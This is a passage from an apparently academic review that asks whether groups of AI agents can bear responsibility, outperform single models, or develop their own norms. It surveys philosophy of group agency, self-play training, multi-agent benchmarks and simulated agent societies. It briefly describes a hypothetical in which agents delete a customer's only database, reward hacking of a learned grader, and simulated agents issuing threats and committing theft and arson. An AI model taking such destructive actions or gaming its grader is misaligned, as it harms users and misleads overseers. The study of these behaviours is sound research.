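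It's also unclear what A has to lose. *AI assertion* argues that assertion is a social practice with norms, so an entity can assert something only if the agents it deals with can sanction it. A human supplier who loses urgent orders loses money, but having fewer urgent jobs isn't obviously bad for A. It would be bad for A if the lower rating reduced the computing credit that keeps it running, so the social view may need the enactive view to explain what A can lose. A weaker notion of sanction would require only that the lower rating make A more likely to keep its next promise.

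Even then, the sanction has to reach whatever broke the promise. If A runs as a series of short sessions, like the copies in Carlini's compiler project, the session that let B down may be over by two o'clock, when a new one takes over A's name and poor rating. The penalty may still have a point, since companies must pay fines even after their staff have changed. *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) quotes legal writers who compare AI systems with corporations, including the remark that corporations take the punishment of other corporations very seriously. A's lower rating might likewise make the other nine more careful. But if A could return under a new name with a clean record, the penalty would do very little.

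The practice may also be borrowed. Language models learned about promises from human writing, and A may apologise only because people do. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that such models only simulate assertion. Borrowing alone doesn't show this, because children also learn to promise from adults, and their promises become their own. The ten programs would give better evidence that the practice was their own if they enforced a rule that people don't have, for example that a promise to one member is owed to whichever member is free.

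Programs could therefore probably give one another a limited standing that governs their own dealings. A's word would count for less than C's, and A couldn't change this just by declaring itself reliable. Children do something similar when they start a secret club and expel a member without any adult knowing. But the children already answer to parents and teachers, and they already understand rules. The programs would have to show that they understand rules too, and Fenoglio would say that nothing they did could show it.

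### Corporations and the responsibility gap

Corporations make the idea of artificial standing less strange. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. Theorists call this a responsibility gap. On the definition List uses, a gap exists when a merely minimal agent does something for which a normal person would have been fully responsible, and nobody else is fully responsible for it.

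A group of AI systems could leave a similar gap. Suppose the ten programs delete the only copy of a customer database to free up space, although the engineer, the model's developer and the company that hired them had all taken reasonable care. List accepts that people are responsible for operating, authorising or designing such a system, but sees no guarantee that their shares of the responsibility will add up to what a person would have deserved for the same act. He compares the designer to a parent, who helps shape a child but isn't normally responsible for what the child does as an adult.

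Others doubt that AI adds anything new here. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem is either one of many hands, in which responsibility is spread over many people, or one of collective agency. Fenoglio denies that accountability can pass to machines at all. He argues that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, people set the goal, configured the permissions and answered for the breach. That shows institutions can make people answer for what AI systems do, but not that those people deserved all the blame, which is List's question.

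List also says that a responsibility gap doesn't prove that the AI system is responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which no person is to blame, but that doesn't make the hurricane blameworthy. An entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them. It also needs the information to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it, and control over which option it takes.

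List thinks that well-organised companies can meet the first condition through procedures such as ethics committees, which let outsiders challenge a decision with reasons. The ten programs could do something similar by having one member review every deletion and letting the rest object. In 2021, List didn't claim that any AI system could yet take part in such an exchange. Language models now discuss moral reasons fluently, so the better test is whether reasons change what the group does, such as whether the deletions stop if B points out that somebody may need the database.

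The knowledge condition is harder for a closed group to meet. List says that agents trapped in an environment with little information aren't fully responsible for what they do there. The programs may have no way to learn that the database belongs to anyone, which would partly excuse them. It wouldn't excuse A for letting B down, because the promise was on the board. Being closed therefore weakens a group's responsibility to outsiders much more than its members' responsibility to one another.

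A member of a group can have control that the group lacks. If any program can delete files before the others have read its message, the choice is that program's rather than the group's. A rule that every deletion needs two approvals would give the group more control, provided no member could get round it. The group would still have that control if an operator could halt everything, just as a company makes its own decisions even though a court can close it.

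These conditions concern what an entity can do, so a group could meet them even if nobody ever demanded a reason from it. In this respect List is closer to the functionalists than to Brandom. Being held to account might still help an entity develop these abilities, as it does when parents treat a child as answerable slightly before the child is.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to bear responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. The law can also make an owner pay without deciding whether the software was at fault, which helps victims but doesn't settle whether the software acted.

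### Whether present systems can reflect on their values

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that AI systems lack capacities an agent needs before it can be responsible for anything. They distinguish three levels of agency. Basic agents pursue goals in response to their surroundings, as bacteria do. Autonomous agents also set their own goals, have a real choice between worthwhile options, and can examine and revise their values. Moral agents can guide their actions by moral requirements and deserve blame when they fail to do so without an excuse.

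Formosa and colleagues deny that present systems reach even the basic level, because these systems pursue objectives that people programmed and don't learn from experience as they run. Like the octopus argument, this objection applies better to a route planner than to ten programs that keep notes. The objection about values is more serious. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values come from outside and who lack the means to question them.

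The other programs might supply those means. People often examine their values because somebody else has challenged them, and B could ask A why it always puts speed before accuracy. A might then write itself a different rule and follow it. But if both are copies of one model, B's challenge comes from the same training as A's habit, so B may share the bias it would need to question. The new rule would also leave the network itself unchanged.

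When Formosa and colleagues wrote, researchers had done little to test how far models can do this. Ward counts self-reflection, including the ability to change oneself, among the conditions for being a person, and in 2025 he knew of no evaluation of it in AI systems. The claim that present systems lack self-reflection was therefore a reasonable judgement based on how they work rather than on direct tests.

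Closed groups face another difficulty. Formosa and colleagues cite Joseph Raz's example of a man in a pit who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. He makes choices, but they are too limited for him to direct his own life. The ten programs have much more choice because they can write any code they like, but nearly all of that code serves a library that someone else wanted.

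### Answering for actions without being conscious

List thinks an AI system could be fit to be held responsible without being conscious, because none of his three conditions requires consciousness. But to matter for its own sake, a system would have to be conscious, or at least potentially conscious. A university can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it to serve people, and List would allow AI systems similar rights for similar reasons. Having those rights wouldn't mean that the system itself had interests to protect.

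Formosa and colleagues also distinguish being a moral agent from being owed moral treatment. A bear that steals food from campers doesn't deserve blame, but torturing it would be wrong. They suggest that some future AI system might be able to weigh moral reasons in a limited way even though nobody could owe it moral treatment. But on what they call the standard view, moral deliberation requires consciousness, and Floridi and Sanders called the idea of a moral agent to whom nothing is owed "utterly unrealistic". Ward worries instead that if AI systems turned out to be persons, trying to control them might be wrong.

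A person who breaks a promise usually wrongs the person she made it to. If List is right and neither A nor B is conscious, A didn't wrong B by breaking its promise, even though B lost three hours and had to rearrange its work, because B can't be wronged. The ten programs might then have a system of promises, excuses and penalties in which no member could be wronged.

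## Whether interaction gives abilities that single systems lack

Suppose someone tosses a coin in another building and nobody tells a group of ten programs how it landed. The programs can debate for a year, take votes and write software that simulates coins, but they will still have only a 50% chance of guessing right. Messages can pass on or combine what the members already have, but they can't supply information about a fact that has never reached the group.

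The data processing inequality states this limit exactly. Let Y be the fact in question, C everything the members have received, and M the messages they produce from it. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I is mutual information, the measure behind empowerment and Riedl's synergy score. If C carries 0 bits about the coin, so does every message. Adding random choices doesn't help, because the programs' randomness has nothing to do with the coin.

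In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the inequality to argue that one agent should do at least as well as a group. An agent that has all of C could work out what messages the group would have written and then give the group's answer, so the lowest error rate it could achieve is no higher than the group's. The argument is sound for an ideal agent that receives everything the group has and uses it perfectly.

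But sometimes no single agent receives everything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example that amounts to three programs that each see a different coin and have to work out whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one coin, or even two, leaves the chances at 50:50, but knowing all three settles the answer. Each program therefore goes from 0 bits of information about the answer to 1 bit when it learns what the others saw. As with the two-key lock, the program needs partners only because somebody has divided up information that one program could have held.

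Agents also don't make perfect use of the information they have. A program that reads the number 8,051 has already received its prime factors in the information-theoretic sense, since only one pair of primes multiplies to that number, but it still has to find them. Checking every prime below 90 would take at most 24 divisions. Ten programs could split these up, with no more than three each, and find that 8,051 is 83 × 97 without any new information from outside.

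Under this limit, a sealed group can't discover today's weather, but it could still work out proofs, programs and chess strategies, which follow from rules it may already have. The important question is whether a group works these out any better than a single program does.

### Improvement inside a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how far a system could improve with nothing coming in. He imagines an agent inside a closed system, whose outputs affect what it later learns. An observer outside judges how well the agent performs but can't send those judgements in. Schaul argues that the agent could master any ability the observer cares about if three conditions hold:

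- Feedback: something inside the system tells the agent how well it is doing, in enough detail and in line with what the observer wants.
- Coverage: the agent keeps producing a wide enough range of experience to learn from.
- Scale: the agent has enough memory and computing power.

His example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The system contains an agent, a list of theorems and conjectures, and Lean, a program that checks proofs. The agent gets one point for every new proof of a statement on the list that Lean accepts. It can also invent smaller results, prove them and store them. It might build up enough of these to prove the hypothesis, and the observer would then stop the system.

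This is a good answer to the objection that a closed group could make no progress. It is also an unusually easy case, as Schaul acknowledges, because mathematical results can be checked reliably. The ten programs can likewise check whether a function passes a test, but they have no comparable way to check whether an essay is moving or software is pleasant to use.

Schaul thought in 2024 that no existing way of training language models provided good enough feedback for tasks of that kind. Predicting the next word keeps a model tied to its data, and human ratings come from outside the system. A second model trained to imitate those ratings can run inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Schaul proposed having agents play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with rules and a score written in code. It's easier to write a reliable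 score for one narrow game than for everything at once, and another critic could drop games that turned out to be harmful or useless.

That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the critic that picks the games still has to share the observer's aims. Schaul also suggests that agents could invent their own games, but he says it is an open question whether any available signal would keep those games in line with the observer's aims. His position paper reports no experiments, and he deliberately ignores limits on computing power when he says improvement could continue without a ceiling.

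The coverage condition can fail even when every output is good. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's patches uses an unusual method that is occasionally the best one, and an engineer retrains the model on 100 of its own patches, picked at random. The chance that none of them uses the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the new model stops using the method, later rounds of training will have no examples to relearn it from. Repeated retraining of this kind can steadily narrow a model's output, which researchers call model collapse. Collapse is less likely if the engineer keeps some of the original data or has a test that picks out good unusual patches.

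Training on model output can also help. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 25,000 records of games played by a model eight times its size. Its average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 39.7%. The records came from a stronger model, so they contained moves the small one might never have found. Ten copies of one model have no stronger model to learn from, and would need some other way to tell their good output from their bad.

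### Learning from an opponent

In games, a system that plays against itself always has an opponent at its own level, and the rules determine who won. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go the same way.

In a 2019 experiment, Baker and co-authors had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, so the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could reach them. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, so nobody rewarded the agents for using tools. But the researchers chose the game and supplied the boxes and ramps, and the physics simulator's rules determined which tricks worked.

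Language models have more recently learned from similar set-ups. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes small programming problems and tries to solve them. Each problem requires it to infer a program, its input or its output from the others. Python checks the answer by running the code, so no human has to mark it.

The solver gets 1 point for a right answer. If s is the share of attempts on which the solver succeeds, the proposer's reward is

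1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

For example, a problem that the solver gets right twice in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75 points, and one that it gets right six times earns 0.25. An impossible problem earns nothing, and neither does one that the solver always gets right. The formula gives the most points for problems that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems to keep scoring well.

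The models practised only on code but also got better at mathematics. A general model with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.9 percentage points on average, and a version specialised for code improved by 15.2. Larger coding models gained more on the overall average: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

"Absolute zero" refers only to the data used in this extra training, since the models had already learned from human text and code. The coding model started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, so that earlier training seems to have mattered a lot. Self-play may have trained these models to make better use of what they had already learned.

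Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by having it play both sides of three competitive games: noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. It got feedback only at the end of each game, when it received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. After 400 rounds of training, it averaged 44.5% on the reasoning tests, up from 34.0%, compared with the 39.7% it reached by imitating the larger model's games. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%.

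The opponent had to improve too. Models that trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its weaknesses, and this approach failed where self-play continued to work. Self-play also needed a correction because the two sides of a game may have different chances of winning. Without it, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 rounds.

These gains are large, but they came mostly from models with little training beyond text prediction. Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2.0 points. Some of the larger gains may therefore reflect skills that any sensible further training would have brought out.

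Self-play is the clearest evidence that interaction between artificial systems can create an ability. But the ability ends up in a single model, which keeps it without an opponent. The ten programs can't benefit in the same way while they run, because their messages and notes don't change the neural network. Someone would have to train it on the records of what they did.

### Groups against single agents

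To find out whether a group of already trained models can do more than one of them, researchers need to give both the same resources. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a simple measure of this, which they call collaboration gain:

Γ = group's performance ÷ best single-agent performance with the same resources

If Γ is above 1, the group did better than the best single agent with the same budget, so collaboration helped. If it is 1 or less, one agent could have done as well with that budget. It is difficult to ensure that the single agent is the best available and that the budgets are equal, and a group that beats a badly designed agent hasn't shown much.

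The broadest comparison so far comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the designs had the same tools and instructions, and a lone agent was allowed more steps to make up for having no colleagues. In the four team designs, agents worked separately, took orders from a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined a coordinator with direct messages between members. The scores below are averages across models:

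| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Change with best design | Change with worst design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Up 80.8% | Up 57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Up 9.2% | Down 35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Up 5.6% | Down 11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Up 1.7% | Down 19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Down 2.1% | Down 14.9% |
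| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Down 39.1% | Down 70.0% |

Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%, so teamwork had no general benefit. For the best design, Γ was about 1.8 in financial analysis but only 0.6 in planning.

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read the news about a company while another read its official filings and a third looked at its operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources one after another and didn't examine any of them in enough depth.

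The steps in each planning task had to be done in order. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages about the other two.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense, since a good agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination still takes effort. But the threshold is only a rough guide. Teams gained a little on office tasks, where single agents scored well above the threshold, and almost nothing on command-line tasks, where single agents scored below it. The statistical model that produced the threshold explained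 about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide.

These numbers have other limits. The two software tasks used only 20 problems for each combination, so changes of 2% there mean very little. The teams were small. The researchers equalised the number of steps more strictly than the amount of text, and estimated that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. This makes the losses more convincing and the gain in finance a little less so. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. If the threshold is real, stronger models should benefit less from teamwork on these tasks and more on tasks still hard for them.

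Tran and Kiela controlled the amount of thinking more directly, by giving single agents and five kinds of group the same maximum number of "thinking tokens", the units of text a model generates while reasoning. Each question required linking several facts, such as finding the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain product. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of group, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent and the best groups all averaged 42% to 43%.

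Groups did better than the single agent at a limit of 100 tokens, but neither could do much useful reasoning with so few. The equal limits may even have favoured the groups, because Google's Gemini models tended to use much less of their allowance when they answered in one call. In one comparison, a group generated about twice as much reasoning as a single agent.

Tran and Kiela's theory predicts that groups catch up when a single agent has trouble using its information. They tested this by damaging the agents' text. When they replaced 30% of the words or word-pieces with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, a group that worked through the problem in separate steps was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the group ahead. Ten programs might therefore have an advantage when a record is long and very messy, but length alone doesn't guarantee one.

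### A vote without a conversation

Many studies compare a group with one answer from a single agent, which gives the group an unfair advantage. A better baseline is the most common answer one model gives when asked the same question several times. The runs don't share information, so any improvement over a single answer comes from having more attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes results from Choi and colleagues in which extra attempts improved accuracy and debate then removed part of the gain. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote among five agents' initial answers raised accuracy to 74.7%, but it fell to 71.5% after the same agents debated.

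His review of nine studies found the same pattern more widely. Groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could also take several samples. Groups averaged 4.2 percentage points worse across comparisons with either repeated samples or a single agent with matched resources, though the gap was only 1.2 points in those that matched resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies by hand, and six of the nine were sceptical checks on earlier claims, so we can't use these averages to judge how often groups help in general. The averages also include some results from Kim and colleagues and from Tran and Kiela, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation of those results.

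A vote improves on one answer only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right exactly when each of them is, so its accuracy stays at 70%. If they answer independently on half the questions and identically on the other half, its accuracy is 74.2%. Voting can also reduce accuracy. Three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

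Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same training. Repeated sampling helps because some randomness in how they generate words makes their answers differ, but it won't correct an error they all learned in training.

Mixing different models should make errors more independent, but that may not be enough, because adding a model with different weaknesses helps little if it is also wrong more often. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a small model from Meta with one from Alibaba, their tendency to be right and wrong on the same questions fell noticeably, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

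### Why talking can make answers worse

Discussion can remove the independence that makes a vote useful. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated exam questions for three rounds. They ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately. An observer who took agreement as a sign of confidence would therefore have trusted the debaters far too often. The debaters got 56.7% of the questions right. A vote among separate answers did slightly better and used fewer tokens, although the difference in accuracy was too small to be reliable.

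He also gives a simple formula for when a round of discussion helps. Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that discussion corrects an agent that is wrong, and b the chance that it misleads an agent that is right. The change after one round is

(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is positive only when p is below a ÷ (a + b).

Suppose discussion corrects 20% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. It then improves a group's accuracy only if fewer than two-thirds of its members start out right. A group that starts with half its members right improves to 55% after one round. A group that starts at 80% falls to 76%, because it has many more right members to mislead than wrong ones to correct. This could partly explain why teams do less well on tasks that a single agent already handles. The formula assumes that both rates stay the same however many agents agree, which is surely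 too simple, since agents often follow a majority.

If the ten programs test each new answer before accepting it, and the test rejects every wrong answer, then b is zero and the threshold is 100%. Discussion can then improve the results but can't make them worse. The test can be a few lines of ordinary code, so the improvement doesn't require another agent.

Groups can also fail to share information, even when sharing it is the reason for using a group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama a choice between four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six other facts favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of them. A single copy with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. Five copies that could discuss what they knew used more than 23,000 tokens and were right only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than choosing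 at random.

Discussion helped compared with silence. Copies that each saw only part of the evidence and voted without talking were right 1% of the time, on almost the same budget. But replacing real discussion with messages taken from unrelated questions worked better, with 24.8% of answers right. In most cases the copies began by choosing the wrong candidate and then repeated one another's opinions instead of listing their private facts. This reinforced the mistake, which the irrelevant messages didn't do. When the other four copies had all chosen the wrong candidate, a copy changed its choice only 4.4% of the time.

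Better models may well share facts more reliably, but the result still shows that a group can have all the information it needs, and plenty of chances to exchange it, and still be unable to use it.

More can go wrong in longer tasks. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, describe how one agent's invented fact or misuse of a tool can spread through later exchanges until the source of the error is hard to find. Kim and colleagues sort the errors in their own tests into unclear instructions, misunderstandings between agents, and failures to check results. They also cite Cemri and colleagues, who had earlier identified 14 ways groups of agents can fail.

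Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work came from errors that spread or went uncorrected. Their estimate was 17.2 times the single agent's when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when a coordinator reviewed their work. The share of tasks that teams got wrong rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's. The estimates of extra work also didn't help to predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams. A coordinator probably catches some mistakes, but the evidence doesn't show that this is the main reason for the differences between designs.

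The overhead of coordination also limits how large a group can usefully become. In tests of web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger groups, each agent used more tokens, and the total continued to grow. Token use indicates little about the quality of the work, but the result suggests that a group of ten is already close to the size at which adding members stops being efficient.

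### What supplies the gain

Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from extra computation. Five agents do better than one agent answering once, but so does one agent given five attempts.

Division of labour explains the gain in financial analysis. The parts of the task were separate enough that agents could read different documents without constantly consulting one another. One program with good notes might do the same work in sequence, but too slowly to meet a tight deadline. The copies that wrote Carlini's compiler could also divide their work, until they all hit the same bug.

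Self-play helps a learner because the opponent keeps the task difficult as the learner improves. A copy of the learner can do this without knowing anything the learner doesn't, so self-play is an exception to the rule that copies add little.

The outside checker is probably the most important of the four. Python checked the answers in Absolute Zero, the rules of the games decided the winner in SPIRAL, and Lean would be the checker in Schaul's example. A group that lacks a checker can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Even a single program can improve if it has one, by making many attempts and keeping those that work. The checker doesn't have to be a person while the group runs, so the ten programs can have one even in a closed system, but they can then gain only abilities that something inside the system can test.

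None of this evidence shows a group of identical models doing something that one of them could not do with the same information, tools and permissions and enough time. Such a group can be faster, and on some tasks it makes better use of a fixed budget. For the group to have an ability that no member has alone, its members must hold different information or control different things, as with the three coins and the two keys.

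## Whether goals and norms arise that nobody supplied

A group can outperform every one of its members at a task and still only be doing what somebody asked. The best evidence of ownership would be a goal or a norm that the group didn't get from anyone. The chess league that the ten programs might start without being asked may not qualify, because language models learn from text that describes many chess leagues, and a single idle copy might have started one too.

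A goal or norm should therefore count as new only if nobody can trace it to the prompt, the tools that the designers offered, the human text that the model learned from, or a human operator who steers the group. The chess league meets this test for the prompt, the tools and the operator, but probably not for human text.

If a goal or norm counted as new only when every ingredient was new, no human norm would qualify. A fairer test is whether someone who knew all four sources could have predicted the result. If ten copies of the model, each running alone, would mostly have started chess leagues, the group added nothing. If they would have started many different things, but the group settled on chess and kept at it, then something that happened within the group determined that choice, even though people invented chess.

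### A game about letters

The cleanest evidence comes from a simple game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli made groups of 24 copies of a language model and repeatedly drew two at random to play. Each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both copies gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each copy could see its own last five rounds, including what its partners had played. The researchers prompted each copy to maximise its own score and didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

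Two copies choosing at random from ten letters would match one time in ten, so most early rounds failed. Then a few letters became popular, and soon every copy was choosing the same one. Three of the four models reached this point by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 copies also agreed, at about the same speed, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

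Games with only two letters, Q and M, show the mechanism clearly. Copies of Llama 3.1 that matched in their first round kept the same letter 99.4% of the time, and those that didn't match switched 97.3% of the time. A slightly more common letter produces more matches, so more copies keep it and it becomes more common still. This doesn't require understanding conventions. Ashery and colleagues show that a mathematical model whose members follow a simple rule, without using language, produces much the same curve.

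In theory each letter should win equally often, but some won far more often than others. When copies could choose from the whole alphabet, this was because they already overwhelmingly favoured A. But Ashery and colleagues also found a bias in groups whose members showed none on their first move. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M, it picked M 50.8% of the time in the first round and 48.7% in the second, both consistent with an even split. In the third round it picked M 56.3% of the time, and its groups went on to favour M.

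The bias comes from how a copy reacts when its first two rounds are both mismatches. A copy that plays M against Q, then Q against M, plays M next 84.8% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, a copy that played Q against M, then M against Q, would play Q next 84.8% of the time, but it does so only 45.1% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that one can't easily deduce the collective bias by examining isolated agents. That is true of an agent that chooses only once. But these percentages describe how a single copy responds to different records, and a researcher could obtain them by inventing the records, without running a group. The model leaned towards M from the start, but the lean appeared only after certain records, which interaction supplied.

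To test how firmly a group holds its convention, they also took groups that had long agreed on one letter and added copies that always played the other. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. In the model groups, the necessary share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one copy in 48) to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 that began by agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any dissenters. The stability of a convention therefore depends a great deal on the model and the letter, and where one dissenter can overturn a convention, it hardly constrains the group's members.

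This experiment partly passes the test for a new norm. The prompt supplied the letters and a reason to match, but not agreement across the whole group, and no operator chose the winner. Human text doesn't obviously favour M over Q after two failures. The result gives no evidence of a new goal, since the copies played for points throughout. It also isn't a norm in the demanding sense of the social view, because a copy that plays the wrong letter loses points under the game's rules and no other copy objects.

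### Notes that outlast their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gives language-model agents more to disagree about. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. They gain energy from food, lose some at every step, and die when it runs out or after 100 steps. They can give energy to a neighbour, take it from one, or use it to produce offspring. They can also leave "artifacts", short texts that stay on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. An agent carries only a brief note from one step to the next, so artifacts are the main way to pass information between generations.

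In the standard version, populations lasted an average of 1,671 steps, which spans at least 17 successive lifetimes. Agents produced an average of 5.3 artifacts each. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan.

Another run produced a political quarrel. At step 2,603, an agent wrote an artifact ordering all beings to report to a certain square. A declaration of independence appeared in another artifact at step 2,664, followed by several manifestos for freedom. At step 2,790, an agent wrote a new order threatening to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. Everyone alive when the first order appeared must have died by step 2,703, so the author of the later order wasn't yet born when the quarrel started. The dispute apparently continued through the texts after the agents who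 began it had died.

The quarrel has plausible sources in the prompt, the tools and human writing. The designers gave each agent a personality, including scores for dominance and honesty, partly to counteract the model's tendency to cooperate, so an agent that issues orders may simply have a high dominance score. The available actions included giving and taking energy, and manifestos and command centres are familiar from human writing. None of these sources explains why the quarrel happened in this run or why it lasted.

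The version with no stated motivation is a better candidate for a goal that nobody supplied. Its prompt gave only the physical rules, yet populations lasted 1,590 steps on average, so agents must have kept eating and reproducing for at least 16 lifetimes without being told to aim at either. But they could see their remaining energy and lifespan, and reproduction was one of the available actions. The model was trained on a great deal of text about living things, so it could have guessed from this information that agents should eat and reproduce.

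A small change to the prompt could matter more than anything the agents worked out together. When the designers encouraged creativity, agents made 9.6 artifacts each, neglected to look for food and died out after 108 steps on average.

The strongest evidence that interaction mattered comes from a version in which agents could write artifacts but not read them. Altruistic acts were less common, and aggression was higher than in any other version. Since the model and the rules were the same, texts by earlier agents seem to have made later agents more cooperative. But the groups that couldn't read artifacts survived longest, 2,251 steps on average, perhaps because they had less text to process.

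All these averages come from five runs per version. The finding that agents formed norms also depends on another language model, which read and labelled the logs. Its labels for groups included coalitions and hierarchies, and a reader looking for hierarchies will probably find some. The researchers compared its analyses with human assessments, which is a useful check on whether the labels fit, but people may also see politics in text that only sounds political.

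### Five simulated towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave ten agents a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents lost energy constantly and had to spend credits to recharge. As with the ten programs' credit accounts, one can ask whether running out of energy gives them anything real to lose. They could pass laws at a town hall, where a proposal needed 70% support, and could vote to remove one another. The agents weren't cut off from the outside world, because they received live news and could search the internet.

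There were five towns with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four used a single model throughout, and the fifth mixed all four models. Each ran for 15 days, unless its agents died out first. The company behind the project published its own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, which gives the crime totals in this table:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | New articles in the constitution |
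|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but failed to sustain themselves, and died within seven days. The two accounts differ on the mixed town, where Akkil and colleagues' counts for each agent add up to 237 crimes.

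The designers, not the agents, introduced theft and arson. They supplied a separate tool for each, described both as criminal, and restricted arson to characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". They included the tools to create moral dilemmas. In the prompt, they also listed punching as a way for an agent to regain influence, before stating that violence was a crime. One agent's role was to manufacture conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary, and another's was to take what it could. Given those instructions, some crime was to be expected.

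The laws have similar origins. On the first day in the Claude town, an agent called Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on agents that did too little, and the others passed it. Flora's role description already stated that the economy should punish inaction, and it gave her the goal of making inaction expensive. Another agent proposed that all public research claims must be testable. Under the designers' constitution, discoveries already needed a verifiable result or a repeatable demonstration to be recognised. A reader of the prompt could have predicted both laws, so neither counts as new.

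The agents could also extend their own powers by writing a new tool and putting it to a vote. If it passed, every agent could use it. Although the societies adopted dozens of new constitutional articles, they added only two tools across all five towns and used them nine times in total.

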